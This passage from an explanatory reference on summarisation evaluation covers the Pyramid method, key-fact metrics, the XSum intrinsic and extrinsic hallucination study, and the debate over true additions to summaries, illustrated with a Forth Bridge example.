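| Wind was the cause | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| The closure lasted three hours | A, C, D | 3 |
| 2,000 passengers went by bus | B, D | 2 |
| It happened on Tuesday | A | 1 |
| The first train crossed at 11 a.m. | A | 1 |
| Nobody was hurt | C | 1 |

Stacked by weight, the units form a pyramid, with a few at the top that everyone included and many at the bottom that only one person did. The score of a new summary is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach:

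P = D / Max, where D = Σ i × D_i

Here D_i is the number of the summary's units that have weight i. If X is the number of units in the summary, n the highest weight and |T_i| the number of units in the pyramid with weight i, then

Max = Σ i × |T_i| + j × (X − Σ |T_i|)

Both sums run from i = j + 1 to n, where j is the lowest weight of any unit in an ideal summary of X units.

For example, a summary might read, "High winds closed the Forth Bridge to trains for three hours. A station café handed out free tea." Its four units have weights of 4, 4, 3 and 0, so D is 11. The tea has a weight of 0 because no reference mentions it. An ideal summary of four units would include the buses instead of the tea, so j is 2 and Max is 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × (4 − 3) = 13. The score is 11/13, or 0.85. Without the sentence about the tea, D is still 11, but Max for three units is also 11, so the score is 1.

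Mentioning the tea adds no points, and in this version of the score it also lowers the result. Nenkova and colleagues define a modified score that sets X to the average number of units in the references, which is four here. Max is then 13 and the score is 0.85 whether or not the summary mentions the tea. In a 2005 evaluation of summarisation systems, the modified score, which does not always penalise an unnecessary detail, distinguished better between systems and was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes.

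Like ROUGE, neither version separates unnecessary details from fabricated ones, because any unit outside the references has a weight of zero. A unit's weight also depends on who wrote the references. A fifth reference by the editor of the Dalmeny newsletter would mention the tea and give it a weight of 1. Nenkova and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by collecting ten summaries for each of three sets of news articles. With a single reference, one summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on which reference was used. Taking the result from nine references as correct, the chance of misjudging how two summaries compare was 35% with one reference, 14% with four and 10% with five. They recommend four or five, which makes the method expensive.

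### Checking a summary against key facts

A cheaper approach uses one list of key facts in place of several references. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, define a key fact as a concise sentence that conveys a single key piece of information and mentions at most two or three entities. They object to relevance ratings because "important content" is too vague a criterion, and replace them with two proportions:

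Completeness = key facts that the summary conveys / all key facts

Conciseness = summary sentences that convey at least one key fact / all summary sentences

Faithfulness is a third proportion, the share of summary sentences without a factual error. FineSurE uses a language model for the matching and fact-checking, but human annotators can apply the same formulas.

In the Forth Bridge summary at the start of this reference, one sentence is about the closure, one is about the tea, and one brings in Brunel, 1890 and the wrong reopening time. Suppose there are four key facts: high winds closed the bridge to trains, the closure lasted three hours, 2,000 passengers went by bus, and nobody was hurt. The first sentence conveys two of these and the others convey none. Completeness is therefore 2/4, or 50%, and conciseness is 1/3, or 33%. Two of the three sentences agree with the source, so faithfulness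 is 67%.

The sentence about tea lowers conciseness but not faithfulness, a distinction missing from the Pyramid score. The proportions can still mislead when read alone. Deleting the sentence would raise conciseness to 50% but lower faithfulness from 67% to 50%, because one of the two remaining sentences would be wrong. A system could therefore raise its faithfulness score by adding correct but unimportant details.

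Conciseness also depends on how a summary is divided into sentences. "High winds closed the Forth Bridge to trains for three hours, and a station café handed out free tea" scores 100% because it is a single sentence that conveys key facts, even though the free tea is unimportant. The score also misses repetition, since a second sentence about the closure would convey a key fact too. Annotators marking spans with PolyTope would catch both faults.

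The list of key facts now determines which details count as important. Song and colleagues consider people best suited to write it, because people understand the priorities of fields such as medicine or sales, but they allow a language model to write it if necessary. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) used both people and models for 225 texts from nine domains, including news, medical papers and meetings. GPT-4-turbo proposed key facts, three other models removed some by vote, and three crowd workers checked whether each remaining fact was significant, correct and relevant.

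The workers kept 2,509 of the 2,673 proposed facts, or 94%. Their agreement was 0.88 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is more reliable than kappa or alpha when nearly all labels are the same. Kryściński and colleagues found far lower agreement, but the tasks differ. Approving a plausible suggestion is easier than choosing a few sentences from a whole article, and workers who saw only the suggestions had no chance to say that something more important was missing.

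Matching the approved facts to summary sentences gave an alpha of 0.58 overall, with 0.80 for lifestyle articles and 0.41 for medical literature. A successor, *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), tailors the key facts to each domain, covers English and Chinese, and reports an alpha of 0.79 for the matching. That shows good agreement on whether a summary contains a given fact, but it doesn't measure agreement on whether the fact belongs on the list. Annotators for *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) judged 420 new summaries against key facts reused from UniSumEval, so any odd choice among those facts carried over.

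### Salience in language models' summaries

Whether a language model should draft such a list depends on how closely its judgments of importance match people's. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) infers these judgments from the summaries models write. The researchers asked models for summaries of different lengths and checked which questions about the source could still be answered from each one. The model presumably treats the information it keeps in a very short summary as the most important.

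By this test, each model was highly consistent and different models largely agreed, but their choices matched human judgements of importance only weakly. The models also couldn't rate the importance of the questions directly, so asking a model how important a detail is may be a poor guide to what it would put in a summary.

This weakens the case for letting several models vote on key facts, as Lee and colleagues did. If the models favor the same kinds of facts, their agreement adds little evidence that a fact matters to people, and a fact that only people would value may never reach the human annotators.

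### Ten headache specialists and three models

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which annotators scored unnecessary content separately from fabricated content. Ten headache specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words, for practising clinicians and trainees. In early 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3.1 answered the same questions using abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each specialist then judged all four answers to five of the other questions, without knowing which answer a colleague had written, for a total of 200 assessments.

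An answer started with 10 points in each category and lost one for every flaw. Fabricated content counted against correctness, along with misinterpretation and fabricated citations. Unnecessary information counted against conciseness, along with excessive length and repetition. The average scores imply these losses:

| Average points lost | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
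| Correctness | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.84 | 1.44 |
| Completeness | 1.14 | 1.60 | 1.74 | 2.14 |
| Conciseness | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.24 | 1.52 |

For unnecessary information alone, the specialists' answers lost the fewest points, 0.1 on average, and Llama's lost the most. For fabricated content, Sonnet's answers lost the fewest, 0.3 points, and GPT-4o's and Llama's lost the most. The specialists' answers therefore also lost at least 0.3 points for fabricated content. One possible reason is that some of their statements, which readers took for expert opinion, had no reference.

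If the rubric had combined correctness and conciseness, GPT-4o and Llama would look almost the same, with 3.08 and 2.96 points lost. With the two scored separately, GPT-4o did significantly worse than the specialists on both. Llama did significantly worse on conciseness (p < 0.001), but its gap in correctness could be due to chance (p = 0.059). The evidence that Llama padded its answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made more errors than the specialists.

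Sonnet and the specialists tied on conciseness, but their deductions were split differently among the subcategories. The specialists' answers lost 0.1 points for unnecessary information and 0.02 for repetition, while Sonnet's lost nothing for length. If the subcategory deductions add up to the total for conciseness, the specialists lost their other 0.36 points for length, and Sonnet lost all of its 0.48 for unnecessary or repeated information. It seems that some specialists wrote too much about important things, while Sonnet kept its answers to a reasonable length but included some unimportant details.

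### When extra detail is useful

Conciseness scores can count useful context as padding. Suppose a summary of the bridge article adds that engineers checked the track before the first train crossed. This detail matches none of the four key facts above, so it lowers the score as much as the detail about the tea does, but a passenger worried about safety might want to know it.

The specialists' comments contain a similar case. One specialist correctly identified the human-written answer to a question but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because "it gave dosing ranges". Another complained about clinically irrelevant doses, such as 120 mg of atogepant, a migraine drug. The two comments are compatible, because a clinician can use a dosing range to write a prescription but has no use for a dose that researchers tested and regulators never approved. A rule that doses are always necessary,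 or always unnecessary, would get one of these cases wrong.

Annotators can best judge whether a detail is important if they know the summary's reader and purpose before they score it. In *Query Focused Multi-Document Summarization with Distant Supervision* (2020), crowd workers saw a query with each summary and decided whether each sentence answered it. Relevant sentences earned 5 points, partially relevant ones 2.5 and irrelevant ones 0. If the query is "When could trains cross again, and was it safe?", the track inspection is relevant and the tea isn't. Annotators may still disagree, but whether a sentence answers a question is easier to settle than whether it is important in general.

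The set questions in the study by Kryściński and colleagues more than doubled the number of sentences that a majority highlighted, which supports this reply, but the workers were still far from unanimous. *ASPECTNEWS* (2021) reports a similar result. Five crowd workers per article selected sentences for a summary of one stated aspect of a news story. A majority chose 51% of the sentences that anyone selected, but all five chose only 7%. Earlier pilot studies had shown that annotators were often unsure how notable a piece of information had to be.

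The researchers concluded that such disagreement is inherent in the task, and they kept all the workers' selections instead of merging them into one consensus summary. A sentence that two of the five workers chose can then receive partial credit, much like a low-weight content unit in a pyramid.

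## Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in the XSum study

Most researchers classify details that the source does not support using a distinction from Maynez and colleagues, who divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Their annotators checked 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from XSum and found unsupported content in about three quarters of them. The summaries written by BBC journalists contained unsupported content about as often as the machine-written ones.

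According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the term "hallucination" came from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Maynez and colleagues use it much more broadly, for any unsupported span.

### Misused material and new material

The distinction depends on where the unsupported content comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms or ideas from the article, while an extrinsic hallucination adds something that isn't in the article.

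Summaries of the article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London contain examples of both. The article mentions Labour's Sadiq Khan as Goldsmith's likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This hallucination is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but doesn't indicate that Khan had ever held it. Another system called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which is intrinsic for the same reason.

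"Nigel Goldsmith" contains an extrinsic hallucination because the article mentions no one named Nigel. The model may have taken the name from Nigel Farage, who led UKIP at the time. The year "2016" in the human-written reference summary is also extrinsic, although it is correct.

Maynez and colleagues suspect that the two types have different causes. Intrinsic hallucinations may occur when a model represents the article poorly and so tends to connect the wrong things in it. Extrinsic hallucinations may occur when the model draws too little on the article while writing and, more like a general text generator, fills in whatever sounds likely.

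### Two rounds of annotation

For the first round, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set. Each article had a human reference summary and one summary from each of four systems trained on XSum: a pointer-generator, a convolutional network, a Transformer trained from scratch, and a Transformer that started from the pre-trained model BERT. The researchers left out a fifth system, based on GPT, because its ROUGE scores were poor.

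The annotators were fluent in English and had completed training and two pilot studies. Three of them compared each summary with its article, marked every unsupported span and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They had strict instructions to ignore all other aspects of the summary's quality.

The second round tested whether the hallucinated summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues excluded the human references, which they presumed to be factual, and the system summaries in which nobody had marked a hallucination, leaving 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries. Three annotators judged each one true or false as a whole and could consult the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary was false if it contradicted the article, and annotators could call it true only if they found support for everything in it.

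The table gives percentages of each source's 500 summaries.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Neither ("faithful") | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 2.6 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 5.4 |
| Transformer | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| Transformer with BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 7.8 |
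| Human references | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | Not judged |

The two Transformers have nearly the same design, so comparing them tests the effect of pre-training better than comparing the systems in the PolyTope study. The one with BERT produced fewer hallucinated summaries, and 34.7% of its summaries were faithful or true, compared with 25.3% for the other. The two did not differ significantly when intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations were counted separately.

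### What the rule of three does to the figures

A summary counts as hallucinated in this table only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. All other summaries count as "faithful", including one in which two annotators marked a false name and the third missed it.

The percentages imply that about 1,531 system summaries count as hallucinated, but at least one annotator marked something in 1,869. About 340 of the roughly 470 "faithful" system summaries therefore contained words that an annotator considered unsupported. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of tests for automatic fact-checkers, uses the same annotations but goes by the majority of the three annotators. Only 10.2% of the 2,500 summaries are free of hallucinations under that rule, compared with 23% under the rule of three.

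The figures in the intrinsic and extrinsic columns are probably too low as well, because a word that two annotators call intrinsic and the third calls extrinsic counts towards neither column.

Requiring unanimity has the opposite effect on judgments of truth, where it makes the systems look worse. A hallucinated summary counts as true only if all three annotators judged it true, so a single annotator who failed to find the evidence could cause a true summary to be counted as erroneous.

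Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of the BERT-based system's hallucinations were erroneous, but the figures in their table work out to 89%. Of the system's summaries, 73.1% were hallucinated, including 7.8% that were hallucinated but true. The higher figure may come from reading 7.8% as a share of the hallucinated summaries instead of all 500. Across all four systems, 93% of the hallucinated summaries were erroneous.

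Annotators judged whole summaries, so one false detail made a summary count as not factual even if its other added details were true. Neither percentage therefore means that nine out of ten added details were false. For example, the GPT-based system got the election year right, but its summary was not factual because it was about a Conservative MP called "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. Later studies that judged details individually found many more of them true.

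### How models learn to add facts

Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 73.1% of the references, a higher share than in any system's summaries. This is expected because each reference is the article's opening sentence, which is missing from the text being summarized.

The extra facts are harmless to a reader, since the journalist presumably had them right, but they are a problem for a model that learns from such pairs. Training rewards the model for predicting each word of the reference. If the reference gives a year, a first name or a party that the article lacks, the model can only get it right by guessing from what it has seen elsewhere. After enough examples, it learns to include such details whether or not the article provides them. Ji and colleagues call this mismatch between article and reference source-reference divergence and consider it the main way data causes hallucination.

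*Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) provides good evidence for this explanation. It splits XSum's training examples into about 50,000 clean ones and 150,000 potentially noisy ones, in which the reference summary names an entity that does not appear in the article. With the total number of examples held constant, models trained on mixtures of the two produced fewer factual entities as the share of noisy examples rose, but their ROUGE scores increased. A developer who chose the training data by ROUGE would therefore have picked the data that led the model to hallucinate more.

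The pointer-generator provides a rougher comparison. It made no extrinsic errors on CNN/DailyMail articles in the PolyTope study, but 63.3% of its XSum summaries had an extrinsic hallucination. PolyTope counts only false additions, while the XSum figure also includes true ones, but this explains little of the gap because very few of the hallucinated XSum summaries were true.

Repairing the references also seems to help. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) covers summaries of hospital stays, where the references are similarly unreliable. Models trained on references with the unsupported sentences rewritten were much more faithful than models trained on the originals, and did better than models trained after the worst references had been dropped.

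Bad references can't fully explain the systems' hallucinations, however. Between 17% and 20% of the systems' summaries had intrinsic hallucinations, compared with 7.4% of the references, so the systems also introduced errors of their own by misrepresenting the articles. The pointer-generator had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations and the most intrinsic ones. Its ability to copy helped it use the right words more often but did not ensure that it related them correctly.

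### Entailment, and how to game it

ROUGE is of little use for finding hallucinations, so Maynez and colleagues also tried textual entailment, which means that one text follows from another. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a summary follows from its article, and compared its estimates with the annotators' labels.

The entailment score had a rank correlation of 0.431 with faithfulness, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1. That is only moderate, but the classifier had been trained on pairs of single sentences, not on whole articles with their summaries. *TRUE* used a larger model and got a clearer result on the same summaries. Its entailment score would rank a random faithful summary above a random unfaithful one about 78% of the time. Word overlap with the article would do so 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

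Maynez and colleagues also tried generating questions from each summary and checking whether the article gave the same answers. The results had almost no correlation with faithfulness (0.044). In one garbled summary, a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question generated from it was what type of mine had collapsed, and the summary's answer, coal, matched the article's.

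Maynez and colleagues also used entailment to pick the best of the four systems' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the BERT-based system alone, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9.

Every sentence of an article follows from the article, so a system can get a top entailment score by copying any one of them. By this measure, "A café at Dalmeny station handed out free tea" is a perfect summary of the Forth Bridge article. Maynez and colleagues point out this problem themselves and recommend combining entailment with a comparison to a reference summary, such as ROUGE, which would give the café sentence a low score.

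Copying can also distort comparisons between serious systems. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted a headline collection by how many of the reference's words came from the source, then trained the same model on different quarters of it. Human raters judged 72% of the outputs faithful for the quarter with the least copying and 89% for the quarter with the most. Entailment scores also rose with copying. The gain in faithfulness is real, but it is weak evidence that a system has become better at writing new sentences. Ladhak and colleagues therefore propose comparing each system with a baseline that copies equally often.

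Summaries can score higher on some metrics without copying from the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to the end of summaries. On most of the metrics they tested, this raised scores about as much as correcting real errors did. Correcting errors did not change scores on SummaC-Conv, a metric based on entailment.

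Summaries made of sentences copied from the source can also mislead. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people check 1,600 of these extractive summaries for problems such as misplaced pronouns. The checkers found at least one problem in 30% of the summaries, and five existing faithfulness metrics were poor at detecting these problems.

More recent detectors are better, but less so than one might hope. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested specialised detectors and language model judges on four datasets. The best specialised detector averaged 73.5% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The best judge, GPT-4o, averaged 77.4% when given no annotated examples.

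### Beyond one-sentence BBC summaries

Maynez and colleagues chose XSum partly because its single-sentence summaries are easier to annotate. They argued that if hallucination is a problem in these summaries, it must also be a problem in longer ones, which are harder to write.

This argument is weak, because the references matter more than the length of the summaries. SummEval's experts gave 81.6% of the longer CNN/DailyMail summaries full marks for consistency, according to *TRUE*. The three-quarters hallucination rate describes systems trained on XSum, and quoting it as a rate for summarisation in general would be a mistake.

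Longer summaries make annotation harder. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared people's labels for whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence judgements by language models. They found signs that people often accept a summary if *most* of its sentences are supported. The XSum annotators could not make this mistake because each summary had only one sentence, but they could still overlook a false word in it.

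The systems are also old. Their immediate successors had much the same problem when trained on the same data. *CLIFF* (2021) tested the pre-trained models BART and PEGASUS and reports extrinsic errors in 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's, even without counting true additions as errors. Today's language models can summarise an article without training on XSum's references, and they make a different mix of errors.

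Researchers still use the annotations, although the systems that wrote the summaries are now outdated. *Thomson* (2026) includes 1,250 of these summaries in its tests of a language model, which has to decide whether the article supports each one. A good result shows that a model can find the mistakes summarization systems made in 2020, which may be easier to spot than the model's own mistakes.

### A second meaning of "intrinsic"

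Many later papers define the two types as Ji and colleagues do, by whether the summary contradicts the source, not by where the material comes from. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) had already attributed this reading to Maynez and colleagues. The two definitions can give opposite labels to the same words:

| Words in the summary | What the article contains | By origin (Maynez and colleagues) | By contradiction (Ji and colleagues) |
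|---|---|---|---|
| "Former London mayor", of Sadiq Khan | Khan and the office, but no sign that he had held it | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| "Nigel" Goldsmith | The name Zac Goldsmith | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| "2016" | No election year | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |

The results of the second round confirm that Maynez and colleagues did not use "intrinsic hallucination" to mean a contradiction of the article. About 22 system summaries had an intrinsic hallucination and were still true. Annotators had to reject any summary that contradicted the article, so these summaries cannot have contradicted it. In a hypothetical example that Maynez and colleagues give, an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, and a journalist who writes "President Obama" in the reference summary produces a true intrinsic hallucination.

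The definition by contradiction is easier to apply in one respect, because annotators don't need to work out where a wrong word came from. That can be difficult when a false claim mixes words from the article with new ones. In "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", the party and the surname are in the article, but the first name is not. One annotator might mark the whole phrase as extrinsic, while another might mark "UKIP leader" as intrinsic and only "Nigel" as extrinsic. In a sample record from Hugging Face's *XSum Hallucination Annotations*, which hosts the data, an annotator marked an entire summary about the golfer Rory McIlroy as one extrinsic hallucination, presumably including a name that was in the article.

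*Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization* (2023) settles such cases by wording alone. An error is intrinsic if the marked words occur in the source and extrinsic if they don't. This rule is simple, but it can give different labels to errors that seem alike. The Forth Bridge summary gives the reopening time as 2 p.m. instead of 11 a.m., which is extrinsic under this rule because "2 p.m." is not in the article. If the summary had given the time as "three hours", a wrong figure taken from the article, the error would be intrinsic.

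Work on language models in general has changed the meaning of these terms further. *HalluLens* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one inconsistent with the model's *training data*, while *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines it as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. Under the second definition, the correct "2016" is not a hallucination.

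## Details that are true but not in the source

Researchers disagree about whether a correct addition such as "2016" should count against a summary. Some hold that a summary should report only what is in its source, while others accept true background or even welcome it. The choice can change which systems rank highest and whether people or models appear more accurate.

### Reasons to stick to the source

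People often read a summary instead of the source, so they can't see which details came from the source. They can't tell true additions from false ones by checking the source either, as the opening date and Brunel's name in the Forth Bridge summary showed.

A reader may also want to know what a particular source states, even where it is wrong. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, imagine a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is true but misreports the passage. The instructions to FaithBench's annotators include the warning "Do not confuse 'faithful' with 'factual'". The same mistake could do real harm in a summary of a witness statement. If the witness says a train left at 10:50 and the timetable lists 10:40, a system that corrects the time without flagging the change removes the discrepancy a lawyer is looking for.

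Background knowledge also goes out of date. Bao and colleagues consider it harmless to replace "President Biden" in a passage with "Joe Biden". But if an article mentions only "the US president", the right name depends on when the journalist wrote it, and a model may supply the wrong one.

### Reasons to allow true background

Maynez and colleagues took the other side in 2020, considering hallucinations acceptable "if they lead to better summaries that are factual", though they noted that the field had no consensus. People draw on what they know when they summarise, and a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. A summary for a particular audience may also need to explain things that the source's writer assumed readers would know.

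*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2022) quotes passages from a BBC article about asylum seekers. The passages refer to Jean-Claude Juncker only as "Mr Juncker", but a model's one-sentence summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, and a reader who hasn't seen the article probably needs them.

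Those who would allow true additions and those who would not largely have different tasks in mind. A lawyer reading a witness statement and a commuter reading a news digest have different needs, so it would be odd to apply one rule to both. But even in a news digest, a system that adds true background will sometimes add false background in the same confident tone. The case for allowing additions therefore depends partly on how often they are true.

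### Two criteria that differ on the 1890 detail

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) state the two positions as formal criteria. They study question answering, where the reference is a short list of correct answers, but the definitions also apply to a summary and its source. Let R be the source and c a claim in the summary. R ⊨ c means the source gives enough evidence for the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means the source contradicts it.

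- **Faithfulness:** the text contains a hallucination if R ⊭ c for at least one claim, meaning that the source does not support it.
- **Factual correctness:** the text contains a hallucination if, for at least one claim, either R ⊨ ¬c or the claim is specific, checkable and false.

Applied to the Forth Bridge summary, they give these results:

| Claim | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
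| High winds closed the bridge for three hours | Pass | Pass |
| The bridge opened in 1890 | Error | Pass |
| The bridge is Brunel's | Error | Error |
| The bridge reopened at 2 p.m. | Error | Error |
| The closure was on Tuesday, if the reporter got the day wrong | Pass | Error |

Valjakka and colleagues concentrate on true additions (the second row). The last row matters more in summarisation than in their setting, because a news article is more likely than a list of reference answers to contain a mistake.

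Under both criteria, a contradiction of the source is an error, so the corrected departure time in the witness statement would fail even the more permissive test. This somewhat weakens the argument that a source may differ from common belief, since someone can allow true background and still forbid contradictions of the source. The remaining dispute is about true additions that don't conflict with anything, such as 1890.

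The wording of the instructions can determine which criterion a labeller applies. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then asked language models to label the same answers. For most pairings of labelling model and answering model, the model's labels were closer to the human ones when the prompt asked about factual correctness instead of faithfulness. The researchers accept that faithfulness is often the right target in summarisation, and object only to using it where the stated aim is to measure truth.

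Readers can't tell from the word "hallucination" alone which criterion a study uses. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles, published at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. They trace how its meaning shifted from text that is unfaithful to its source to several others, including text that is false about the world. Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues want to restrict the term to confident, incorrect answers, which would exclude all true additions that Maynez and colleagues count as hallucinations.

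### About half of BART's additions were true

To find out how often additions are true, Cao and colleagues judged them one at a time. They took 800 summaries that BART had written of XSum articles and used software to pick out the entities: people, places, organisations, dates, numbers and the like. Two of the researchers and three graduate students then labelled the 2,838 entities by this procedure:

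1. Check whether the source supports the entity in the context where the summary uses it. If an entity has several parts, judge each one separately. The source supports the surname "Juncker", for instance, but not the first name or the office.
2. If the entity appears in the source but the summary misuses it, label it an intrinsic hallucination.
3. If the source doesn't contain enough information, search Wikipedia or Google. Label the entity factual if the search confirms it, and non-factual if the search refutes it or finds nothing either way.

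| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| True addition | 441 | 15.5% |
| False or unconfirmed addition | 421 | 14.8% |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 55 | 1.9% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that more than half of the hallucinated entities were factual, which is correct only if the intrinsic ones are excluded (441 of 862, or 51%). Including them lowers the share to 441 of 917, or 48%. An earlier version of the study, *Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinated Entities in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), covered 200 summaries and found that 119 of 224 hallucinated entities were factual, or 53%. "About half" fairly describes all three figures.

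Agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two annotators) of 0.809 on a subset of 800 entities. The task was easier than most of its kind because software had already chosen most of the words to judge, so annotators rarely had to decide where an error began and ended. It also helped that anyone can look up a name or a date.

Added names of people were much more reliable than added dates and numbers. Dates made up 32% of the non-factual additions but only 9% of the factual ones, and for plain numbers the shares were 13% and 4%. So roughly three quarters of the added dates and numbers, such as the year a bridge opened, were false or unconfirmed, compared with a little over a third of the added names, such as a politician's first name.

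One of Cao and colleagues' examples shows how easy it is to miss a false addition among true ones. An article reported that Keira Knightley had married James Righton in Mazan, Provence. BART's summary called Righton a "British musician" and placed the wedding in France. Cao and colleagues use these as examples of true additions, although any reader who knows where Provence is could infer the country. The summary also called Knightley an "Oscar-winning actress", but she had never won an Oscar. Cao and colleagues don't comment on this error, which a reader would be likely to believe.

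### Why the earlier XSum study found so few

Maynez and colleagues also studied XSum summaries, but found that only about 7% of the hallucinated ones were true. The most obvious reason for the difference is that they judged each summary as a whole, so the Oscar claim alone would have made the Knightley summary false.

Suppose that the 917 hallucinated entities were spread at random across Cao and colleagues' 800 summaries, and that each had a 48% chance of being true. By a rough calculation, all the hallucinated entities would be true in about a third of the summaries that had any. Counting summaries instead of entities can therefore lower the figure from a half to a third, but not to 7%.

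Another part of the gap arises because the annotators checked different things. Cao and colleagues labelled entities, whereas Maynez and colleagues required evidence for everything in the summary. The sentence "Zac Goldsmith has been elected mayor of London" is false because he lost the election, even though it contains no false name or place.

The studies also used different models. BART is a later pre-trained model than the ones tested by Maynez and colleagues, whose results suggested that pre-training helps.

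Unlike Maynez and colleagues, Cao and colleagues did not require a unanimous verdict before counting an addition as true. But both studies treated an addition as non-factual when nobody could confirm it, so both may understate how many additions were true.

### Estimating truth from a model's probabilities

Looking up every name is slow, so Cao and colleagues tried to predict the labels automatically. They hide an entity in the summary and ask two language models to fill the gap. One sees only the rest of the summary, and the probability it gives to the hidden entity is the prior. The other also sees the source, and its probability is the posterior. For an entity e made up of word pieces e₁, e₂ and so on, with c as the rest of the summary and S as the source:

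p_prior(e) = Π P(e_t | e_1 … e_(t−1), c)

p_posterior(e) = Π P(e_t | e_1 … e_(t−1), c, S)

The source should make a correct entity more likely, even if it never mentions that entity. For example, an article about a Mr Juncker addressing the European Parliament makes "Jean-Claude" a much better guess. The source should offer little extra evidence for a false entity, whose probability tends to be low with or without the source.

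A simple nearest-neighbour classifier then compares the entity with the labelled entities most similar to it in the two probabilities and in whether they appear in the source. It told factual entities from non-factual ones with 91% accuracy, but calling every entity factual would have been right about 85% of the time. The posterior contributed the most. Removing it lowered the F1 score from 81.8 to 70.3, while removing the prior lowered it only to 80.1.

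The classifier was weaker at identifying true additions. It found 85% of them, but only 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions actually were. A model's probabilities also reflect associations the model has learned, which aren't always true. For example, Brunel is so strongly associated with Victorian bridges that an article about the Forth Bridge might well make his name more likely, although he didn't design it.

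The labels were still useful for training. Cao and colleagues trained a summariser with a penalty for each entity in the reference summaries that the classifier labelled non-factual. In one setting, the share of entities absent from the source fell from 42.0% to 37.2%, while the share labelled as true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. ROUGE-1 fell slightly, from 45.1 to 44.6. The same classifier set the penalties and identified the true additions, which is a reason for caution, but two independent measures of faithfulness also improved. It seems possible to discourage false additions without discouraging all additions.

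### Grey areas in FaithBench

FaithBench has separate labels for additions that readers might accept. Its 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans in 750 summaries: ten language models' summaries of each of 75 passages. They used three labels for anything that was not plainly consistent with the passage:

- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all. A train is 2 hours 45 minutes late, and the summary has "almost 3 hours".
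- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. The passage gives the price of "Tesla's Model S", and the summary adds that Tesla makes the car.
- **Unwanted:** a hallucination that is not benign, either because it contradicts the passage or because it is an addition that is not factual.

The "benign" label covers very different kinds of additions. In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, "I ate a lot for lunch" becomes "Overeating causes obesity", which may be true but isn't relevant to a summary of what someone ate. Another adds that the University of Mississippi has a "diverse student body", which is a judgement based on figures in the passage rather than an outside fact. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether a true addition is worth including.

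The definitions also overlap. If a passage says water has a smell and the summary calls it odourless, that detail is unwanted because it contradicts the passage, but world knowledge supports it, which suggests it is benign. Annotators could give a span more than one label. Bao and colleagues ranked the labels from best to worst as consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted, and gave each summary the worst label found in it.

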